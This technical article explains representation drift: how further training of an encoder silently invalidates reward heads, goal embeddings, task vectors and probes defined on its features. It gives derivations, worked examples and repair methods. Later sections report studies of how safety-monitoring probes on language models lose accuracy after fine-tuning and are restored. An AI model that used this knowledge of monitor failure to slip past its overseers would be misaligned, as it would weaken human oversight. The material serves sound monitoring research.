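# Representation drift and the stability of objectives defined on learned features

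## How an objective comes to depend on learned features

Representation drift is the change in the features a neural network computes for the same input as training continues. It becomes a problem when a system stores its objective (the quantity it should maximize, or the state it should bring about) as numbers that only have meaning relative to those features. Robots that learn from camera images often store their objectives this way, and so do many systems that train or monitor language models. If someone trains the network further without updating the stored numbers, the objective can reward something its designers never chose.

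### The parts

A camera image is a large grid of colour values, and no short formula over those values identifies the images in which a cup stands upright. Designers therefore pass each image through an *encoder*, a network that turns an observation into a vector of numbers. This vector holds the image's *features* and is also called a "latent" or "embedding". According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an encoder often reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 values to about a thousand.

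Several smaller components depend on the features. A *world model* predicts how the features will change when the agent acts. A *reward head* is a small function, often linear, that maps features to a reward. A *goal embedding* is a stored feature vector representing the state the agent should reach, and the reward is the current state's closeness to it. Murphy writes this closeness as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current state and the goal. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from a network's features. A probe and a reward head can be the same mathematical object, but people fit probes to inspect a network and reward heads to steer an agent. A probe becomes part of the objective once its output is used to compute the reward.

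### Three ways to store "the cup is upright"

Suppose a team wants a robot arm to set fallen cups upright. An encoder E maps each camera image x to features E(x).

The team may label a few thousand images as upright or fallen and fit weights w and a constant b so that r(x) = w·E(x) + b is high for upright cups. After that, the running system no longer needs the labels, and the objective consists of w and b.

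It may instead photograph one upright cup, store the feature vector g = E(photograph) as the objective, and reward the arm with r(x) = −‖E(x) − g‖, the negative distance between the current features and the stored ones.

To decide when the arm has finished, the team needs a cut-off for the distance. They measure the distance to g for other photographs of upright cups and choose a cut-off ε that most of them satisfy. The arm has succeeded when ‖E(x) − g‖ ≤ ε. The cut-off is a distance in the feature space of E, and w, g and ε refer to cups only through E.

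Real robots already plan like this. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a tabletop arm that plans with a video encoder. The operator supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into a map of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers. At each step, a planner searches for the action sequence whose outcome, as predicted by a world model, is closest to that map. The arm carries out the first action, and the search starts again. On three reaching tasks, this brought the gripper to within 4 cm of its target. Both the goal map and the world model depend on the encoder, since the world model learned from about 62 hours of robot video to predict this particular encoder's output.

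Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, combine all three forms in simulated manipulation tasks. Their encoder works on a graph of detected objects. They average the embeddings of the last frames of the demonstrations into one goal vector and reward the agent with the negative distance to it. Several states can lie near that vector and still fail the task, so they also fit a small classifier on the features and add a bonus to the reward whenever its output reaches a threshold chosen on validation data.

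Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a similar scheme for an industrial arm that puts a small cube into a container. They would keep a bank of embeddings from the endpoints of successful demonstrations, score each new attempt by its distance to the nearest entries, and compare the score with a threshold for that task. One variant also trains a small reward head. Their position paper reports no results for the reward yet. It treats the encoder layer, image preprocessing, pooling and normalization as parts of the method that must stay fixed. Resizing images differently can change the features even if the network's weights don't change.

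The three forms also require different data to rebuild. A team needs the original photograph for a goal vector, labelled images for a head, and newly measured distances for a threshold, because distances under a new encoder may be on a different scale. Since w, g and ε alone are not enough to rebuild the cup objective, a careful team also keeps an *anchor set* of raw inputs, with labels where possible, on which it can compare the old and new encoders.

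### Why the encoder keeps changing

New data is the most common reason to change the encoder once the objective works. For example, the robot moves to a kitchen with different light, the encoder performs poorly on the new images, and the team trains it on them.

Training on new tasks can also cause learned features to drift. In *Learning New Tasks via Reusable Skills* (2026), researchers trained a robot policy on a sequence of tasks, then passed the same demonstration inputs from old tasks through an earlier checkpoint and the final one. The joint representation of vision and language moved 1.4 times as far under plain sequential training as under the paper's proposed method. For features just before the action output, the ratios were 5.7 and 6.9. These ratios compare two training methods and don't give the absolute size of the movement.

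Fine-tuning a finished model has the same effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a language model through reinforcement learning using a fixed dictionary of components, of which 32 are active at any time. The overlap between the active set and that of the base model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, a turnover of about 28%. The changes were largest near the output. The biggest change in any one component was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) similarly reports that a fine-tuned reward model drifted mainly in its middle and final layers. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that the later layers of an image classifier drifted faster than the early ones. Reward heads usually read the late layers, so they tend to depend on the least stable features.

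Sometimes a better model replaces the old one. *V-JEPA 2* appeared in June 2025, and by October 2026 *Slot-JEPA* (2026) was using version 2.1 in its comparisons on a robot arm. In one comparison, *Slot-JEPA* replaced the world model of V-JEPA 2.1 but kept its features and goal distance, and success rose from 35.2% to 58.3%. A goal vector stored before that change would still have been valid, because the encoder had not changed. Some agents never stop training their encoder, because they learn it together with the reward head.

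A short stretch of further training can make a probe inaccurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes that matched a model at one point in its training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps, in all six pairs tested.

### Drift, distribution shift and an edited objective

Suppose the robot begins to leave cups on their sides and still receives a high reward. This could have at least three causes, each requiring a different fix.

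If the encoder has drifted, an old image file passed through it today gives a different vector from the one it gave when the team set the objective. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines drift as this difference between the embeddings of one input at two training steps. A frozen encoder has zero drift by construction. The paper tests an extra reward term for a language model, computed from embeddings. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of that term was 0.002 with a frozen encoder and 0.087 with an encoder that kept training.

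The inputs may instead have changed, which is *distribution shift*. For example, someone may have bought glass cups or knocked the camera a few degrees to the left. The encoder still gives every old image the same features, but the features of the new images fall in regions where nobody fitted or checked the objective. Freezing the encoder does not prevent this.

A person may also have changed the objective by refitting w, swapping the goal photograph or loosening ε. Such a change may be legitimate. It should appear in a change log, and a team that doesn't keep one can easily mistake the change for drift.

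To distinguish the first cause from the other two, researchers can run the same saved image through the current encoder and a saved copy of the old one. If the outputs differ, the features have drifted. The causes sometimes occur together, and often one leads to another, as when a team responds to a distribution shift with further training.

Drift is a special case of an older problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal when it refers to entities in the agent's model of the world and a better model replaces that one. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a given temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to. De Blanc proposed translating states of the new model into states of the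 old one and applying the old goal to the translation. In a toy case, where a corridor of four positions turns out to have five, this correctly kept the goal at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large models.

Drift in a learned encoder is harder to notice than the missing atoms in de Blanc's example. The encoder's output usually keeps the same number of dimensions, so the product w·E(x) still computes without an error and returns an ordinary-looking reward.

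### The term in neuroscience

Mice that have learned a virtual maze keep running it well for weeks, even though neurons in their posterior parietal cortex change which part of the maze they respond to. Neuroscientists call this change "representational drift". In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed recordings in which 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning had changed that tuning within two weeks. They fitted a linear decoder, which estimates the animal's position from a weighted sum of neural activity, to one day's data and applied it to other days. Its error grew with the number of days between, but fell quickly once they let the weights change by roughly 12–25% per session. The decoder is the closest thing in a brain study to a linear reward head, and with fixed weights it became less accurate while the animals'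 behaviour stayed much the same.

In *Learning continually with representational drift*, Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) strictly define representational drift as a change in the neural representation of a task that accumulates over time while performance on the task stays the same. If performance changes, they call it learning or forgetting. They concede that the definition assumes identical inputs at both times, which are rare in biology. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* traces part of the apparent drift to changes in how the viewer takes in the same picture. Engineers can meet this assumption more easily, because an image file does not change between two tests.

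In machine learning, representation drift is defined more loosely as any change in the features of a fixed input, whether performance rises, falls or stays level. This definition suits stored objectives better, because stable performance proves little about them. Performance depends on the whole network, including output layers that may still be learning, whereas a stored objective is not updated as the features change. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that when training mixes in stored examples of old tasks (a method known as replay), the later layers can adjust to the drift of the earlier ones.

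A network's features can change substantially while its task performance stays high. Si and Qin trained recurrent networks on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. With replay, almost all accuracies on earlier tasks stayed at 0.95 or above, but the correlation between activity patterns on the same trials fell to 0.59 across the most distant checkpoints. A neuroscientist would call this drift with behaviour intact. A reward head from the first checkpoint would have received quite different features at the last, and whether its scores still made sense would depend on the direction in which those features had moved.

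### The remedies

Engineers have tried six kinds of remedy. Freezing the encoder prevents drift but also stops the features from improving. Training the encoder and the objective together lets the reward head adjust as the features change, as long as correct rewards remain available for training. A *target network*, a delayed or averaged copy of a network, supplies training targets that change slowly. Regularizers penalize moving features or weights away from their old values, though Si and Qin found that a stronger penalty on feature movement lowered accuracy on new tasks. Backward-compatible training shapes a new encoder so that its features can be compared directly with stored features from the old one. Realignment allows drift and then fits an *adapter*, a small map between the old and new feature spaces. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, this restored the probes in all nine cases.

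## What breaks when the encoder changes and the objective does not

An encoder update can reverse what a stored objective rewards even if the new features hold the same information as the old ones. A linear change of the features can cause this, and in that case we can calculate exactly how the rewards change and how to correct the objective.

### The rule for reward heads

Let φ(s) be the features that the encoder computes for state s, and let the reward head be r(s) = w·φ(s) + c. Suppose that after further training the encoder computes φ′(s) = Aφ(s) + b. The matrix A can rotate, stretch or mix the features, and the vector b adds the same offset in every state. If A is invertible, anyone who knows A and b can recover the old features from the new ones.

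A new head with weights w′ and constant c′ keeps the old reward if it gives every state its old score:

w′·(Aφ(s) + b) + c′ = w·φ(s) + c

The left side equals (Aᵀw′)·φ(s) + w′·b + c′, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Matching the terms in φ(s) gives Aᵀw′ = w, and matching the constants gives the rest:

w′ = A⁻ᵀw and c′ = c − w′·b

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. No other linear head reproduces the old reward if the states' features vary in every direction.

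An unchanged head now computes (Aᵀw)·φ(s) + w·b + c, so its weights relative to the old features are Aᵀw instead of the intended w. The scores stay correct for all states only if Aᵀw = w and w·b = 0, which means that every feature vector has moved at right angles to w. Even large drift in those directions leaves the scores unchanged, while a small movement along w changes them. The total distance that features have moved is therefore a poor guide to the error in the scores.

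A pure shift adds w·b to every score, which keeps their order but can still change behaviour. Suppose the arm receives a small penalty at each step until the cup is upright and the episode ends. If the shift turns that penalty into a small bonus, the arm gets a higher total score by never setting the cup upright.

In practice nobody knows A, but a team with labelled anchor images doesn't need it. If the old head came from an ordinary least-squares fit, repeating the fit on the same images with the new features produces w′ and c′. If the fit penalizes large weights, repeating it no longer gives exactly w′ and c′, because stretching a feature changes the size of the weight it needs and therefore the penalty.

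### A quarter turn

For example, an encoder with two features might map an upright cup to (2, 0) and a fallen cup to (0, 1). The head has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant, so it assigns 2 to the upright cup and 0 to the fallen one. Further training rotates the feature space by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The rule gives the corrected weights w′ = (0, −1). A second team has stored the upright cup's old features, (2, 0), as a goal embedding.

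| | Upright cup | Fallen cup |
|---|---|---|
| Old features | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| New features | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Old head on new features | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected head on new features | 2 | 0 |
| Distance to the old goal vector (2, 0) | 2.83 | 1 |
| Distance to the re-encoded goal (0, −2) | 0 | 2.24 |

The old head now gives the fallen cup the higher reward, and the fallen cup is also closer to the old goal vector. With a cut-off of 1.5, the arm would classify a fallen cup as a success and an upright one as a failure. Cosine similarity to the old goal also favors the fallen cup, which scores 1, the highest possible value, while the upright cup scores 0.

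The corrected head returns the original rewards, and re-encoding the goal photograph with the new encoder restores the original distances of 0 and 2.24. The team would not have noticed the problem from the features alone, since both vectors have kept their lengths and the distance between them is unchanged.

### Why re-encoding a goal can fail

Suppose the goal is a cup standing upright on a mark. The first feature measures how far the cup is from the mark and the second how far it tilts, so the goal has features (0, 0). An upright cup away from the mark has features (2, 0), and a slightly tilted cup on the mark has (0, 1). Their distances to the goal in feature space are 2 and 1, so the tilted cup earns the higher reward.

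Further training stretches the second axis fivefold. The goal photograph still encodes to (0, 0) and the misplaced cup to (2, 0), but the tilted cup moves to (0, 5). The misplaced cup is now closer to the goal than the tilted cup, which reverses the original order even though the team re-encoded the goal correctly. Measuring a new cut-off doesn't help either, because any cut-off that accepts the tilted cup at a distance of 5 also accepts the misplaced cup at 2.

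The goal photograph shows where the arm should end up, but not how much tilt is as bad as a given distance from the mark. The old encoder's geometry set that trade-off, and the update changed it. If d is the difference between the old features of a state and those of the goal, and the update turns d into Ad, the new squared distance is dᵀAᵀAd. This equals the old squared distance for every d only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which holds for rotations and reflections. If A also scales every direction by the same factor k, states keep the same order by distance, and the team has to multiply its cut-off by k. For any other A, the team would need to undo the change with A⁻¹ before measuring distances.

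A linear head can be corrected for the same stretch. Before the stretch, weights of (−1, −1) give the misplaced cup a score of −2 and the tilted cup a score of −1. Afterward, the rule changes the weights to (−1, −0.2), which keeps both scores the same. The team can make this correction because the head has its own weights, which set how much each feature counts relative to the other.

Shifting every embedding by the same vector leaves the distance to a re-encoded goal unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every feature turns them into (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a similarity of 0.995. A robot that stops when the similarity between its current state and the goal reaches 0.9 would then stop almost anywhere.

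### What each form of objective survives

The table shows how six kinds of change affect the two stored forms, with and without a repair. "Refitted" means that a new linear head was fitted using correct labels.

| Change in the features | Old head | Refitted head | Old goal vector | Re-encoded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Fails unless it leaves w in place | Survives | Fails | Survives, with the old cut-off |
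| Shift | Order survives, scores move by w·b | Survives | Fails | Distance survives, cosine similarity may not |
| Uneven stretching | Order survives only if w lies along an axis of the stretch | Survives | Fails | Order can change |
| Nonlinear but reversible change | Usually fails | May need a nonlinear head | Fails | Order can change |
| Collapse | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails, and every state appears to reach the goal |
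| Lost information | Survives only if w gave it no weight | Survives only if the reward did not depend on it | Fails | Usually fails |

"Fails" here means that nothing guarantees the old ranking. A small rotation may leave most states in the same order, and some rotations may happen to preserve the order of all of them.

A nonlinear change to the encoder can keep all the information in the features and still leave the old reward impossible for any linear head to compute. Suppose the new encoder turns the features (x, y) into (x, y + x²) and the old reward was y. The old reward now equals the second feature minus the square of the first, which no weighted sum of the two can produce. A small network could learn the old reward from labelled images.

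If the encoder collapses, giving nearly the same features to every input, a reward head returns almost the same reward everywhere, and a team would probably notice that the arm had stopped learning. With a re-encoded goal, every image has nearly the same features as the goal, so the distance is close to zero and the system reports success wherever the arm is. Training methods that learn an encoder and an objective together need a safeguard against collapse.

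The new encoder can also weaken information without removing it. If it shrinks the tilt feature a thousandfold, A is still invertible, but a head that gave tilt a weight of 1 now needs a weight of 1,000. Random variation of 0.01 in that feature then changes the reward by 10, which makes the repaired head useless even though the rule still formally holds.

### Tasks stored as vectors

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns how its world works and later receives a task as a short vector. This vector depends on the encoder just as a reward head does, and an agent may store hundreds of these vectors.

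*Successor features* are one way to build such an agent. For a given way of behaving, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected sum of the features φ the agent meets after taking action a in state s, with each successive step discounted by a further factor of γ. If the reward is w·φ, the expected future reward is w·ψ(s, a), so a new w gives the value of the same behaviour on a new task. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), the agent obtains w by regressing the rewards of labelled states onto their features.

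Task weights follow the same rule as heads. If φ becomes Aφ and the agent relearns ψ, then ψ becomes Aψ, and changing the weights to w′ = A⁻ᵀw preserves the values because w′·Aψ = w·ψ. If the task never ends, adding a constant b to the features adds the same amount, w′·b/(1 − γ), to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. An agent that relearns ψ but keeps the old w will choose actions based on the wrong future rewards.

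A team can also make the reverse mistake and update φ but not ψ. The old tasks continue to work, because their weights w and ψ both belong to the old encoder. Errors begin with the next task, because the team fits its weights on the new features and then multiplies them by the old ψ. The encoder, successor features and task weights therefore need to come from the same version.

The encoder often has its own training objective, which makes a mismatch easier to create. Successor features typically need a separate mechanism for learning φ (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*). Features learned for one purpose are not guaranteed to suit the predictions that the agent builds on them, a problem that Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call "the curse of φ" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a newer method, TD-JEPA, which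 trains φ and its predictor together with a single loss. This reduces the mismatch, but φ keeps changing for as long as the predictor learns, so a task vector computed halfway through training is not guaranteed to keep its meaning to the end.

*Forward-backward representations* avoid separately chosen features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how much time the agent will spend in state s′ if it starts with action a in state s and then follows the policy numbered z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. (B may also take an action as input.) A task enters as

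z = E[r(s)B(s)],

the average of B over the training states, weighted by their rewards. The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. To reach one particular state, z is simply B of that state.

If B becomes CB for some invertible matrix C, the average becomes Cz. Touati and Ollivier show that the policies and their estimated values stay the same if F changes to match and the team recomputes z. A task vector z is a sum of features, so it changes with them as a goal embedding does, whereas a head's w multiplies features and has to change the opposite way. For a rotation, the two corrections are the same. For the fivefold stretch, the second entry of z is multiplied by five and the second entry of w is divided by five, so confusing the two corrections would make that entry wrong by a factor of 25.

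Suppose B gives the upright cup the vector (2, 0) and the fallen cup (0, 1), and the team stores the upright cup's vector, z = (2, 0). After the quarter turn, this stale z selects the policy that (0, 2) used to select. That is twice the fallen cup's original vector, and doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy. If the networks are accurate, the arm will now lay cups on their sides as skillfully as it used to stand them upright.

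Training usually includes an extra loss that makes the entries of B uncorrelated and equal in size. This prevents B from being stretched, but Touati and Ollivier note that it can still be rotated. Two training runs can therefore produce equally good agents whose task vectors are not interchangeable. This matters because retraining from scratch, which invalidates every stored z, may be the better way to update such a model. When Jeen pre-trained models on a small dataset and fine-tuned them on a larger one, they did no better than models trained from scratch.

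To recompute z, a team needs the new B and either the reward function or rewards for a sample of states. The average has to run over the same distribution of states that trained F and B, so new training data can change z even if B stays the same. Touati and Ollivier give a correction for samples from another distribution. For a task with a single target state, re-encoding the target is enough, because the distribution only changes the length of z. If the task also includes states to avoid, the constant that sets the penalty may need adjusting.

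Recomputing z also cannot recover lost information. The formula treats any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero, but still returns a vector that looks normal. With B fixed and F fully trained, the resulting policy is optimal for the closest reward that a weighted sum of B's entries can express. Its shortfall on the true reward is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the two rewards. At γ = 0.98 that factor is 100, so the guarantee is weak unless the gap is very small. When Jeen added noise only to the observations that B received in a simulated walking robot task, leaving the inputs of F and the policy clean, the agent misidentified its task.

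### Why features move when the task stays the same

Features can move even when the network has nothing new to learn, because many different hidden codes produce the same output and training does not constrain the network to keep the same one. A team therefore cannot trust its stored objectives just because it has frozen the data and the task.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into hidden features h = W₁x, and the second turns those into the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden features from h to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

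The output layer follows the same rule as a reward head. Each row w of W₂ is a linear head on the hidden features, and replacing W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes w to Q⁻ᵀw. Training makes this correction to the output layer but not to a separately fitted head or probe.

In a simulation, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden features, then moved the network's weights in small random steps through settings that all solve the task equally well. The network's output stayed constant, but the decoder's error rose rapidly.

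How far the features can drift depends on the kind of solution. If any weights that solve the task are allowed, the hidden code is almost arbitrary. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues took a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden features in the shape of an elephant without affecting its answers. Solutions with the smallest possible weights, for a given task and dataset, differ only by a rotation or reflection. In terms of the survival table, drift among these small-weight solutions would break a stored goal vector but leave a re-encoded goal intact. Drift among other solutions can stretch the space and break the re-encoded goal too.

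It is uncertain which of these applies to a real encoder. Braun and colleagues prove that resistance to random noise in the weights favours solutions whose hidden features and output weights are small. Such solutions also differ from one another only by a rotation or reflection. Neither resistance to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data favours them. Training methods that penalize large weights might therefore confine drift mostly to rotations, but the proof covers only linear networks with two layers.

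Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can also change their hidden features without changing their outputs. The outputs stay the same if two hidden units are swapped along with their connections, or if a unit's incoming weights are doubled and its outgoing ones halved. The swap reflects the feature space, and the doubling stretches it unevenly. A unit with no outgoing weight can take any value, which can change every distance in the feature space without affecting the outputs. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

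These results establish that features can move freely without changing what the network does, but not that ordinary training moves them, because the analysis assumes no learning algorithm and the researchers constructed the random walk themselves. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows that training does move them in a linear network that keeps learning from a stream of examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates each update from a few examples, so every update is noisy. When the noise makes the network worse at its task, later updates correct it, and the weights only fluctuate around the best value. Nothing corrects noise that moves the weights from one equally good solution to another, so those steps accumulate and the hidden features diffuse for as long as training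 continues.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the features of an input drift more slowly the more often that input appears in training. If this carries over to larger encoders, features will drift fastest for rare states, including goals that the robot has hardly ever reached.

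## Measuring drift and telling moved features from lost ones

After an encoder update, a team needs to know whether its stored objective still scores states correctly and, if not, whether the new features still contain the information the objective depends on. The team can determine both by comparing three reward heads on saved inputs, but not by measuring how far the features have moved.

### Preparing the anchor set

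Before the update, the team saves the old encoder, the old head and a set of raw, labelled anchor images. Afterward, they pass each anchor image x through both encoders to get pairs of old features φ(x) and new features φ′(x). They should also check that the old encoder still reproduces features recorded before the update, because a change in image resizing would otherwise look like drift.

The anchors need to cover the states that the objective must tell apart, including rare ones. If 990 of 1,000 anchors show an empty table, an average over the set barely reflects changes in how cups are represented.

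The team fits the map on some anchors and tests it on the rest, keeping near-duplicates, such as neighboring frames of one video, in the same group. Separate test anchors are needed because a map between two spaces of 1,000 features has about a million adjustable numbers. If it is fitted on fewer than 1,000 pairs, it can reproduce those pairs perfectly and still fail on every other image.

### Three measures of movement

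*Displacement* is the root-mean-square length of φ′(x) − φ(x), divided by the root-mean-square distance of the old features from their mean, with both averages taken over the anchors. It requires the old and new features to have the same number of dimensions, and it counts a rotation of the whole space as movement.

The *residual after the best rotation* removes that part. Let the rows of a matrix X be the old features of the anchors and the rows of Y the new ones, with the mean of each column subtracted. The rotation or reflection Q that brings YQ closest to X is Q = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. The residual is ‖YQ − X‖ / ‖X‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the residual is zero, all distances between anchors are the same as before, so ranking the other anchors by their distance to a re-encoded goal from the set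 gives the same order as before.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the similarities between anchors instead of the vectors themselves. For every pair of anchors, the team takes the dot product of their old centered features and enters it in a table, XXᵀ. The new features give a second table, YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and in its linear form it equals

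CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if the new features are a rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled copy of the old ones. It also works when the two encoders produce different numbers of features.

### How a small average movement can reverse an objective

Suppose an encoder has 1,000 uncorrelated features. Of these, 999 describe the light, the table and the arm, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The last feature is +0.5 for an upright cup and −0.5 for a fallen one, and the two cases are equally common. The reward head uses only this last feature. The table below shows the effects of four different updates.

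| Update | Displacement | Residual after best rotation | CKA | Old head | Fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup feature changes sign | 3% | 0% | 1 | Prefers every fallen cup | Correct |
| Cup feature disappears | 2% | 2% | 0.99997 | Same score for every cup | Same score for every cup |
| The other 999 features change sign | 200% | 0% | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 500 of the other features stretch fivefold | 283% | 283% | 0.74 | Correct | Correct |

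The two updates that ruin the objective barely change any of the measures, while the two harmless ones move the features furthest. A linear head's score changes by w·(φ′(x) − φ(x)), and two states swap ranks when the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the original gap between their scores. Displacement averages over all 1,000 directions, but the score here depends on only one of them. A team with a linear head should therefore record the change in score alongside displacement, separately for each group of anchors.

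The way drift is reported can also make it look small. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated drift by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments while keeping a toxic-comment classifier fixed. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With noise of 0.028 per coordinate, the AUC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. The paper equates noise of 0.02 per coordinate with a turn of about 1°, but over 896 coordinates that noise has a total length of about 0.6. Added to an embedding of length 1, it produces a turn of roughly 31°.

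The experiment is weak evidence about real updates, which Sahoo and colleagues warn may produce a different kind of drift. They also report near-chance results after adding one fixed vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because such a shift should hardly change the order of a linear classifier's scores. Their measurements are still a useful warning that a team monitoring confidence alone could miss a failure, since the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy dropped to about 52%.

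### The three-readout test

The team now scores the held-out anchors in three ways, always starting from the new features:

- with the old head, unchanged
- with the old head after an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) that carries the new features back into the old space
- with a fresh head, fitted to the labels of the other anchors

The map requires pairs of old and new features but no labels. The team also scores the old features with two baselines: the old head, and a head fitted to the same labelled anchors as the fresh head. Without the second baseline, if the fresh head failed because it had only 200 labels, the team could mistake that failure for lost information.

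| Old head | Old head after the map | Fresh head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Any movement left the head's scores largely intact |
| Fails | Works | Works | The information has moved |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The property is still readable, but not in the way the old head read it, or the map had too few pairs |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone or no longer linearly readable |

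The third row is the easiest to misread. Fitting an affine map from the new features to the old ones by ordinary least squares, then applying the old head, gives exactly the same scores as regressing the old head's scores on the new features. So with enough pairs, the mapped head fails only if no linear function of the new features comes close to the old scores. A fresh head can still succeed by using a different cue. For example, the old head may have recognized upright cups by their shadows, and the new encoder may have dropped shadows but kept the angle of the handle. The fresh head is correct on the anchors, but it is a new objective and may disagree with the old one on images unlike the anchors.

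If all three heads fail, the team can fit a small nonlinear network to the labelled anchors. If that works, the features still contain the information, but in a form that a linear head can't use. If it fails, the information is probably gone, although a failed fit doesn't prove this. Going back to the old encoder is then the only sure way to recover the old objective.

### Probes on a model that keeps training

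*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports both moved and lost information in experiments on small language models. Probes that read a model's internal activations fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps in all three training runs. Probes also failed when transferred between models trained from different random starting points, in all six pairs tested. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored the original performance in all nine cases, so the information in these cases had moved.

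The paper then restricted the map to find out what kind of movement it had undone. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps limited to one or four independent directions recovered almost none of it, but a non-rotational change in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly all of it. These results come from three pairs, only one of which compared a model with its own later checkpoint. If they hold more widely, re-encoding a goal photograph may not be enough to restore the old ranking of states.

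Fresh probes also failed in two other experiments. One trained the model to move its activations toward reconstructions of themselves. This removed content that probes could previously read, but the model still predicted text as well as before.

The other experiment began with a model in which extra heads had kept chosen words readable during training. Those heads were removed, and training continued for 2,000 steps, with new probes fitted along the way. The probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 steps and to 0.80 by the end, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the heads. Each condition was run only once. Because each probe was fitted to the current representations rather than stored from earlier, mapping the representations back to an old space would have recovered little.

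### Probes after quantization and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran a broader test of stored probes on two chat models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse. Duan fitted the probes at six layers, five times each, then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the probes without refitting them. This gave 2,520 combinations of probe and update. Duan counted a drop in AUC of 0.05 or more as large.

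Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, caused large drops in only 0.8–3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, 43–54% of cases showed large drops, and about one probe in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70. These percentages come from fewer independent models than the number of cases suggests. The five repetitions refitted only the probe, and half of the LoRA update conditions in the main family merged an existing addition into the weights instead of training a new one, so the fine-tuned cases come from eight training runs.

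In most of these cases the information had moved. Across 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In a separate grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and a map fitted without labels repaired all of them. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, but the averages were much closer to full recovery. The personal-information probes reached 0.853–0.861 with the map, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new activations before fitting, the map made the probes worse, so the recovery depended on matching activations from the same input.

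AUC can understate the damage to a system that must rarely raise false alarms. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of true cases they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by about 12 percentage points. A team should test its objective at the cut-off the running system uses.

Duan also tried to predict the drops from information available before the update. For models, probes or updates left out of the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual drops was 0.67–0.72, compared with 0.58–0.64 for simple group averages. Such predictions can help a team decide what to test first, but the team still has to run the tests.

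### Directions that turn while the probe still works

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found far less damage after a heavier form of training. The study used four base models and two successors of each, an ordinary chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Tsatsos trained a probe on the base model to separate safe from unsafe requests, using 450 prompts from the XSTest test set. Its safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process.

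In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. The unchanged probe's AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

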